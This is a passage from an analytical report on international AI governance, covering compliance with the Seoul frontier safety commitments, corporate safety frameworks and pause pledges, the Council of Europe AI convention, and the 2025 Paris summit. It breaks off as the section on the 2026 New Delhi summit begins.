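Four of the first 16 signatories came from new entrant states: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Samsung Electronics and the internet company Naver from South Korea. The others were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The UK government highlighted the signatures from China and the Emirates. When it updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on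 7 February 2025, it added four signatories: the American companies Magic and Nvidia and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax.

Signing required less of some of these companies than of OpenAI or Google. The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and few models from outside the United States and China come close. An Emirati or South Korean developer could reasonably argue that most of the text did not yet apply to its products. By signing, it still joined a list of the world's leading AI companies and gave its government some evidence of being a serious participant. However, the hosts expected every signatory to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit.

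Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute, used her statement for the summit to restate the institute's commitment to open-source language models. Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so an open-source developer has to settle any question about severe risk before release. A safety framework written in advance would therefore be especially useful to the institute, but it has not published one.

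### How many signatories published a framework

The usual source on compliance is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the signatories that have published a framework for evaluating and managing severe AI risks. METR does not vouch for the quality of the frameworks. As of December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one.

| Home country | Framework published | No framework for severe risks |
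|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| France | None | Mistral AI |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |

The classifications of IBM and Samsung are debatable. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists both companies separately from the six that had published nothing relevant. A more generous count would include Samsung, for a total of 13, but a framework for AI on devices does not obviously address the severe risks that the signatories had in mind.

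The deadline seems to have worked for companies willing to comply. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Naver published its framework in 2024 and G42 in 2025, according to the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But progress then almost stopped. METR listed 11 frameworks in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, and had added only Nvidia's by December.

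The most recent evidence covers fewer companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, assesses nine developers using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine had signed in Seoul. Of those seven, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai still had not, 16 months after the deadline. The institute classed the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and the other three as in progress, though for Anthropic, at least, the rating relied on the company's own survey answers. For the full list of 20 companies, Zhang and colleagues still used METR's December count when they presented their paper in June 2026.

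The three Chinese signatories have the worst record of any country's companies, but Chinese developers have also made safety promises at home. Zhang and colleagues describe a separate set of commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. These companies promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek signed the Seoul commitments, so Chinese firms may pay more attention to domestic promises. However, a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Zhipu has yet to publish the framework it promised in 2024, although its chief executive, Peng Zhang, has personally signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

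### What the published frameworks contain

METR's count can include a company whose framework is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared all 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, grouped into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

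The thresholds, on which the Seoul procedure depends, were among the weakest parts. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, even though the signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Most also used phrases like "may consider" to keep discretion over drastic steps such as a pause. Seven of the 12 had no provision for internal audit.

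Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that young companies in a new field would be expected to do badly against the standards of nuclear power. Their comparison between the companies is more informative. A developer that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, and some criteria require judgement. The researchers also worked at SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, one of the companies assessed. Campos (2025), who founded SaferAI and co-authored the study, disclosed SaferAI's role in the framework in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*.

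Legislators have since turned parts of the Seoul promise into law. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must supply a framework to the AI Office. Mistral has signed the code, so European officials may eventually receive a framework from it that the public has not seen. Negotiators are reusing the Seoul commitments in the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, due in November 2026.

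### Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause the development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems. Companies face the same prisoner's dilemma as states, because a developer that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors and may not make the world any safer.

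It is unclear whether Anthropic broke its word to the governments in Seoul. The signatories had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and this promise did not depend on what competitors do. But they had also reserved the right to change their approaches if they gave public reasons, and Anthropic gave one. If this were a contract, a court might have to decide which clause prevails, but the commitment is voluntary, so readers can decide for themselves.

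Anthropic's reasoning is strongest if its rivals are less careful, because dropping out of the race would then leave the most dangerous work to them. But the company could already foresee competition when it signed in 2024. A promise to stop is also most valuable when stopping is expensive, and a company that will stop only if its rivals do has promised very little. METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without ever crossing a clear line that forces a decision. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a rule for when it must.

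According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do. The institute's expert reviewers complained of shifting standards and urged Anthropic to reverse the change, but still gave it the highest grades of the nine companies, both overall (C+) and for its safety framework (B-). Anthropic's reputation suffered little relative to its competitors', since they had made similar changes or had promised less from the start.

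By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, on the condition that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. Only governments could arrange most of what the companies were asking for. Neither company offered to go first, defined what would trigger a pause, or said who would decide.

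Roughly speaking, the more a Seoul promise demanded of companies, the less well they have kept it. Writing a framework is easy, and most signatories did it. Adding safeguards to a model is harder, but it lets a company release the model. Keeping the promise to stop could make a company lose its position in the market, and the firm that had pioneered these policies dropped that promise in less than two years.

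### The White House and Hiroshima promises compared

The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, including testing by outside experts and labelling of AI-generated content. The list closely follows eight commitments that American companies began making to the White House in July 2023, so a study of those commitments is indirect evidence about this part of the Seoul text.

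Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met each indicator by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first group, lowest, at 13%.

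Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta and Nvidia, all of which signed a similar promise in Seoul. However, a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Actual compliance could be much higher, but nobody outside the companies can tell. Wang and colleagues consider this a flaw in the commitments, because the White House created no means of monitoring them.

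The Seoul text is better designed for measuring compliance than the White House commitments. It asked each company for a specific document by a specific date, so METR could check compliance without searching hundreds of web pages. The share of signatories with a framework (60%) is not directly comparable with the average for the White House commitments (53%), since publishing one document is much easier than satisfying 30 indicators.

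In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Leaders at the Seoul summit pledged to support its use. In February 2025, developers could begin reporting through a common questionnaire that covers seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD publishes the answers in full, so readers can compare companies question by question.

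The Future of Life Institute found substantive reports from only three of the nine companies in its index: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Meta, Mistral and xAI, which are also based in G7 countries, had submitted nothing, and neither had the three Chinese companies. The scheme asks companies to describe their practices in their own words and does not require them to set a threshold or to stop at one, so a company with poor safeguards could still file a complete and honest report.

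### The network of government testing institutes

If companies will not bind themselves for long, governments need to be able to examine the models. In the Statement of Intent annexed to the Seoul Declaration, the ten countries and the European Union announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. The steps they considered included sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests together. They set no budget or timetable and gave the network no right to see any company's model.

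The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had agreed to the Statement of Intent but did not take seats of their own. Kenya, the only African member, had not been party to the statement. Membership was thus slightly more open than at the leaders' meeting that proposed the network.

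The members began with joint tests, in which American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same trials on a model from Meta to see whether different institutes would get comparable results. A government can rely on another's findings only if both measure the same thing. Singapore then led an exercise in ten languages, including Korean, Malay and Kiswahili. A further round in 2025 covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools.

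The language tests show how a state without a frontier laboratory can contribute. Developers do much of their safety work in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Kenya could help test models in Kiswahili, and South Korea, which had opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024, could help test them in Korean. Singapore supplied much of the organisation. Ministers in Seoul had already recognised that testing methods must take account of linguistic diversity, and this is one of the few sentences in their statement that led to identifiable work.

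In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name describes its technical work accurately enough but no longer indicates what the measurements are for. The change probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

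## The Council of Europe's binding AI convention

The Council of Europe's 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other states negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, but only the EU had ratified, and the treaty was not in force.

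### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe (2024) published the text, which has 36 articles. Governments that join must ensure that people develop, use and retire AI systems in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Most of the duties take the form "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures" on a subject such as privacy, equality or accountability. The word "maintain" allows a government that considers its existing laws good enough to leave them as they are. Some provisions are weaker. A party takes measures on the reliability of AI systems only "as appropriate", and it "is called upon" to enable supervised environments for testing new ones.

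The treaty's rules on remedies are its most concrete. If a welfare office uses an AI system to refuse someone a benefit, for example, the government must have measures in place so that the office documents how it used the system, the applicant can get enough information to contest the refusal, and an authority will hear a complaint. Hoxtell (2025) points out in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the treaty creates no new rights, though judges could draw on it when applying existing rights to decisions involving AI.

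Each party must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The parties meet as a Conference of the Parties, and each reports to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty and help to settle disputes, but it cannot impose fines. A party that disagrees with its recommendations can withdraw at three to four months' notice.

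### What a party may choose for private companies

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also "address risks and impacts" from companies' other AI activities, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's main principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

Three signatories have declared whether they will apply the convention's obligations to companies, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. Norway will apply them, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them. The other signatories can wait until they ratify to decide, and any party may change its declaration later.

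Suppose a bank, rather than a welfare office, uses AI to turn someone down. If Norway ratifies and keeps to its declaration, a customer there should have the same protections against the bank as against the state. In Ukraine, the customer's protections would depend on what the government considers appropriate. The treaty does not define "appropriate", so a government could try to argue that voluntary guidelines are enough.

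Hoxtell describes this arrangement as an "opt-in", which is accurate for the detailed obligations. But every party must do something about the risks from companies, and none may use the clause to reduce its existing human rights obligations. This minimum is low and hard to enforce, since the Conference is the only international body that would examine a party's measures.

### How far the treaty reaches frontier AI

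The treaty does very little about frontier safety. It contains no capability threshold and does not mention loss of control or AI help with biological weapons. Under its risk-management article, governments must require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". The treaty sets no specific testing duty for advanced models, and a government could decide that a given model needs no test.

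The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In Seoul, by contrast, companies promised to assess frontier models before and during training where appropriate.

A government could argue that the duty to manage risks covers a model capable of helping someone kill thousands of people, because such a model threatens the right to life. This seems a fair reading, but other parties would not have to accept it. The preamble also allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, so the parties could later negotiate one on frontier models.

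The EU reached frontier developers through its own law instead. Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025), in *Regulating AI from Europe*, note that the AI Act and the Convention were ready at almost the same time, in summer 2024. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so OpenAI has legal obligations in Europe that the US government never negotiated or approved. The EU can do this largely because few companies want to give up its customers, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the EU's ambition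 to set international benchmarks to its large single market. Uruguay could pass an identical law, but a developer could leave Uruguay and lose little business. Foreign governments can still put pressure on the EU, and Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, reported concern in Europe that such pressure might work.

### The closed drafting sessions

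Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* lists the 11 non-member states that took part in the talks: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China and India were absent. Only Council of Europe members could vote, but Hoxtell concludes from seven anonymous interviews, mostly with participants, that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks.

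In September 2022 the United States proposed that only potential parties to the treaty should draft it. This would keep out the civil society groups and companies that attended as observers. Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in favour.

Accounts differ on whether the negotiating committee agreed to the closed group. In its report on the following meeting, the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, reported that there was no formal approval by consensus (ICC, 2023). The Council of Europe's minutes, however, treat the group as agreed by the committee in September. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* quotes a Euractiv report, based on anonymous sources, that under American pressure the secretariat had recorded the proposal as a decision. The excluded observers asked to join the group or at least to watch, but the sessions stayed closed.

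According to the same Euractiv report, Washington wanted to keep countries' positions private. Officials told Hoxtell that positions had been leaking and that closed sessions would be faster and more candid. This argument is common in diplomacy, since negotiators find it easier to drop a demand that outsiders have not heard. But the Council of Europe had worked without closed drafting before. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* notes that civil society helped shape the Council's modernised privacy convention.

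The observers could still comment on drafts in the plenary sessions but had little time to read them. Hoxtell credits them with the requirement to assess AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They had much less success with the two exemptions they cared about most.

### The bargain over companies and national security

The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and to let a state exempt them. The United States wanted companies left out unless a state chose to include them. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. Congress had not settled on an approach to AI regulation, and the Biden administration's powers extended mainly to federal agencies and their contractors, so American negotiators had reason to avoid promising rules for everyone else.

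The talks stalled at a plenary in January 2024, two months before the deadline. According to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. The United States had no vote, but the Council of Europe badly wanted its signature.

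Either model would have let a government leave its companies alone, but the Commission's version would have required it to exempt them publicly from a human rights treaty. Hoxtell reports that the final wording spared the United States this embarrassment. In return, the Commission got a requirement that each party address the risks from companies and declare how it will do so.

The two sides swapped roles on national security, with American officials wanting the treaty to cover it. This was partly to stop countries with poor human rights records, such as China, from joining while exempting their security services. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and had insisted on keeping it out of the AI Act. They gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty, and the Americans eventually gave way. A party therefore need not apply the treaty to activities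 that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities still comply with international law.

Each of the two strongest negotiators thus got an exemption for what it was least willing to regulate. The treaty's firm obligations mostly cover the use of AI by public bodies outside security and defence. The other non-European states had less visible influence. Canada and Japan mostly reinforced the American position, and Hoxtell does not credit the five Latin American delegations with any particular provision.

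### Many signatures and one ratification

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reported. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state of the Council of Europe. None of the EU's 27 countries had signed separately by October 2026, so the missing ratifications would most likely have to come from signatories such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. Even if four of them had ratified on 23 October, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

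Only five of the 11 states outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate the treaty have signed it: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Sixteen states signed in the first year. The four that signed in the second year, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania, are all Council members. Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify the treaty under President Trump.

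Signing already has some legal effect, since a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the Convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), which discusses his analysis, suggests two reasons for the delay in ratification. Ratification takes parliamentary time and legal checks, and it would also activate the Conference of the Parties, which could develop shared expectations of what the treaty means. A government that has signed already has the good publicity and may see little reason to hurry.

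The delay also keeps out most of the new entrant states. Norway could sign because it is a member, and did so on the first day. India, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates did not take part in the negotiations, so they cannot sign. They can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if the Council of Europe invites them with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. South Korea, Brazil, Chile and Ghana have expressed interest in becoming observers.

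### Whether wide membership was worth weaker duties

Critics argue that the negotiators accepted a weaker treaty to gain more members. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve outs* reproduces a statement in which dozens of civil society groups asked for equal coverage of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemption for security. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. This gap is serious because companies own many of the systems that affect people's rights, for instance in hiring or lending.

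Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, replied that effective rules had to be "binding yet flexible", so that countries with different legal systems could adopt them. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the organisation's secretary general, said the world needed a legal standard with support on several continents, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*. North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, singled out the convention's flexibility for praise when his country signed, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

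The compromise had little effect within the EU, where the AI Act already applied. Several member states, including France and Germany, said openly that broad participation mattered more than an ambitious text. A weak treaty was a greater risk to people in countries without such a law, and most of those countries did not take part in the negotiations.

The drafters' argument would be stronger if the convention had gained broad membership. They made their largest concession to keep the United States involved, and the United States now looks unlikely to ratify for years. Hoxtell points to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which spread well beyond Europe over two decades, so it is too early to call the strategy a failure. A later American government could also ratify this text more easily than a stricter one. But parties outside the EU would be left with the weaker duties whether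 or not the United States ever joins.

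## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third AI summit, called the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Frontier safety was a small part of a much longer agenda. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, although both had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts.

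### Five themes and a second chair

Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists the French organisers' five themes as public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. "Public-interest AI" means systems built mainly to serve society's long-term welfare. Frontier safety now came under the theme of trust in AI. The agenda and the guest list both grew, and participants came from more than 100 countries.

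India co-chaired the summit and helped prepare it. Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry led the working group on governance, which met for seven months. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group brought together 29 states, six international organizations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Its members looked for points of consensus and tried to map the field, from technical standards to safety frameworks.

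Little of this work survived in the summit's main text. The Council of the European Union circulated a draft of 7 February to member governments in its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In that draft, participants declared that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version, they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums. This was the one substantive change in the last days of negotiation, and it removed the clearest trace of India's contribution. The public record does not show who asked for it.

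### What France wanted

The French government had economic reasons to prefer a wider subject. The summit's organisers hoped it would bring investment to Europe's AI sector, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron promoted France's nuclear electricity to companies looking for data centre sites, and mocked the American slogan "drill, baby, drill" with his own "plug, baby, plug".

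*France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, reports that France secured investment commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years. The United Arab Emirates pledged €30–50 billion of this for a data-centre campus in France, which made one of the new entrants a major investor at the summit. These were promises of future spending, which investors can scale back or delay.

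France also had a developer to promote. Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, publishes the weights of many of its models, and the signatories in Paris said their solutions would focus on "open AI models". That phrase also suited China, whose companies release open models. A summit about severe risks would have been less convenient for Mistral, which had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. No public evidence shows that Mistral's interests influenced the agenda, but the French government had less reason than the British to focus on the Seoul promises.

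### What the Statement adds and leaves out

The safety paragraph is three sentences long. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". As in the leaked draft, they praise the earlier summits but only "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They also promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" (broadly, the spread of false or manipulated content) and working on transparency.

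The Paris statement does not repeat the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm or mention cybersecurity, biotechnology, loss of control, thresholds for severe risk or the International AI Safety Report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) presented the text as building on the two earlier declarations. That description is generous, because the signatories commend the earlier work but do not carry its main concern forward.

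They have more to say on other subjects.

- **Access.** Founding members launched a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" to support shared data, models, computing power, training and finance, partly for developing countries.
- **Energy.** The signatories record that a summit had discussed AI's use of energy for the first time. They welcome an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy data.
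- **Work.** They "recognize the need" to learn more about AI's effects on jobs, and propose a network of observatories to study them.

The signatories also want innovation to thrive while "avoiding market concentration", a goal that suits any country without a large technology company. On these subjects, the Statement commits governments mainly to discussion and research. The exception is the platform, which involved institutions and money but had been launched only by its founding members.

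### Who signed

Published totals of signatories vary, partly because the French presidency said more countries might sign in the hours after the event, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, while Climate Action later counted 61. China signed, though it had endorsed neither government text in Seoul. India, South Korea, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Norway also signed.

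EU member states accounted for most of the rise from 28 countries at Bletchley to 58 in Paris. All 27 signed individually in Paris, whereas only six had done so at Bletchley, where the EU endorsed the text on behalf of the whole bloc. Outside the EU, the number rose from 22 to 31. The number of African states rose from three to seven, with South Africa, Morocco, Senegal and Djibouti joining Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Some countries that had supported the Bletchley text did not sign in Paris, including the United States, Britain and Saudi Arabia.

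### Why the United States refused

The US government gave no immediate reason for refusing, so the evidence for its motives consists of one public speech and several second-hand accounts. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors.

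Vance also attacked two European laws that are not mainly about AI, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the GDPR, which covers personal data. Velasco and colleagues had warned before the summit that an agenda as broad as France's could draw the summit series into disputes over issues like social media regulation. Vance might have raised these laws at a narrower summit, but the French agenda made them easier to raise.

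Vance's dislike of regulation explains his speech better than it explains the US refusal to sign the Statement. The Statement imposes no rules. Its signatories list innovation as a priority and leave the treatment of open models to each country's legal framework. Even the line about market concentration is close to Vance's complaint about incumbents. He did not mention the Statement in his speech.

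The declaration's wording is a more likely cause. An official from a signatory country at the talks said the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The signatories made "international governance" a priority and reaffirmed their commitment to a scientific panel and a global dialogue at the United Nations. CSIS also reports American objections to references to inclusivity and diversity, and LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentions concerns about the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI".

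The Biden administration had accepted inclusivity as one of three shared goals in Seoul only nine months earlier, so the change of president probably mattered more than any change in the drafting. As Worldcrunch pointed out, the Paris statement was the first international document drafted since Donald Trump's return to office, and the refusal to sign it showed other governments what to expect. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, so the refusal did not reflect a rule against summit texts.

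### Why the United Kingdom refused

British ministers gave the same explanation for months. Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament two weeks after the summit, said that Britain agreed with much of the text, but that the government felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated this almost word for word in a letter that July.

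The Statement supports the complaint about security, because it does not mention misuse by terrorists, the threat that British officials had put first at Bletchley. A note attached to the text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits the Statement to civil uses of AI. That limit alone cannot explain Britain's refusal, because the note describes it as the approach of previous summits, both of which Britain had hosted or co-hosted. Even within that limit, governments could have discussed AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons without discussing their own armies.

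Britain had also tried to change the text. In another parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Clark (2025) reported that British officials had "worked hard" for wording that balanced opportunity with security but could not agree on every part. The safety paragraph in the 7 February draft is identical to the final one, so any British efforts to change it in the last few days failed. Britain did sign separate agreements at the summit on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on the workforce, so it evidently had no general objection to the wider agenda.

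Two pieces of evidence count against the official explanation. Unique Tokens quotes a person close to the British government who called the wording "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it did too little. The timing also led many people to suspect that Britain was following Washington, though Alex Norris, a government minister, denied this the next morning, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025).

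Hostility to regulation explains Britain's refusal less well than that of the United States. The British government favoured light rules and wanted AI investment, but it had also promised a law on the most powerful models, as Ritchie and colleagues describe, and Twycross was still promising AI legislation in July. Britain's concern about security was probably genuine. Still, it had accepted vague texts before, and refusing this one alone, in front of a French host, would have been much harder than refusing it alongside the United States, its closest ally.

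Britain wanted to lead on AI safety, and Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that refusing to sign damaged the country's standing.

France would have struggled to satisfy both Britain and the United States without losing the support of others. A stronger passage on security might have won over Britain, and perhaps not troubled the United States much. The AI policy researcher Brundage, responding to Vance's speech in *Emergency blog post*, was encouraged that Vance had talked about AI security at all. But the Americans seem to have wanted less of the language on inclusion and international governance, which was part of what the summit offered developing countries.

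### What lasted

The public-interest platform became Current AI, a foundation that supports open data, tools and other shared resources for AI. It began with $400 million in pledges from governments, companies and philanthropies, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. France, India and Germany were among the countries that backed it. The foundation was potentially the summit's most useful result for countries that cannot afford their own AI industry. Still, the initial pledges were less than 0.5% of the investment France announced for itself.

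Two other initiatives dealt with energy and the environment. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, led a Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports that the coalition launched with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, announced that the agency would open its observatory on 10 April to collect data on AI's electricity demand. The task is modest, but governments need this data to plan power grids, and the IEA already had the staff and expertise to produce it.

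None of these bodies tests frontier models or checks whether companies keep their safety promises. That work stayed with the network of government institutes and with outside groups such as METR.

### Whether a wider summit had to say less about safety

Many people who work on AI safety thought the summit had abandoned its purpose. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign the Statement, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". On the American broadcaster NPR, the summit series was described as "becoming less and less about safety" (Shivaram, 2025). Critics also objected that the Seoul deadline for proposing thresholds passed without mention in the Statement.

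Macron and his AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, opened the summit by stressing inclusivity and consensus, according to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025). Their case for covering more than safety is understandable. A government with no frontier developer can do little about loss of control, but it has to deal with AI's effects on jobs, electricity and public services, so it has more reason to send a minister to a summit that covers them. Velasco and colleagues accepted part of this argument, warning that a summit devoted only to safety might seem preoccupied with AI's dangers and neglect its benefits.

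The proposal for a core group would have let France keep its five themes without neglecting the work begun in Seoul. The group would have worked on advanced AI in one track, while a larger set of countries discussed the public interest in another, with the host free to set that second agenda. However, the countries outside the core group would have had less say over the most dangerous systems.

It is also unclear whether a warning about severe risks would have lost France many signatures. More than half of the non-EU countries that signed in Paris had endorsed such a warning at Bletchley, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. France needed a wider subject to attract some of the newcomers, but it could have added jobs and energy to the Bletchley language instead of replacing it.

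## The New Delhi summit of February 2026

India hosted the fourth AI summit, called the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the first in a developing country and the largest so far. The Indian government made the spread of AI the summit's main subject, and the word "safety" does not appear in the summit's declaration. By 24 February, 89 countries and two international organizations had endorsed it, including the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, and China.

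### What India wanted

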